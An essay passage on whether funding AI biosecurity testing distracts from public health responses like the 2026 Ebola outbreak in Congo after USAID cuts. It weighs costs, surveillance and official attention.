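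The argument that AI biosecurity is a distraction starts with the diseases people are dying of now. In their opinion article *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) blame the failure to contain Ebola on the lack of a vaccine, weak health care, conflict and aid cuts. Better tests of AI models would not have changed any of these. AI biosecurity receives too little money for this argument to work as a complaint about budgets, but senior officials' attention is also limited, and focusing on a possible attack leaves them less time for an outbreak that is already killing people.

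One argument for funding prevention regardless is that it costs very little. The $1.4 billion that the White House requested for Ebola would fund CAISI at its 2026 maximum for 140 years, and preventing one attack could save far more than that. This is a good reason to keep testing AI models, although it doesn't show that the tests prevent anything. The same reasoning supports disease surveillance, which costs little compared with a large outbreak and also works against natural diseases, so the argument doesn't justify cutting surveillance.

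The two outbreaks are good evidence that AI biodefense depends on public health, especially in Ituri, where the first delay occurred because nobody recognized the disease. They provide almost no evidence that AI testing caused the cuts. Officials talked about reorganization, not AI, when they defended the Ebola response.
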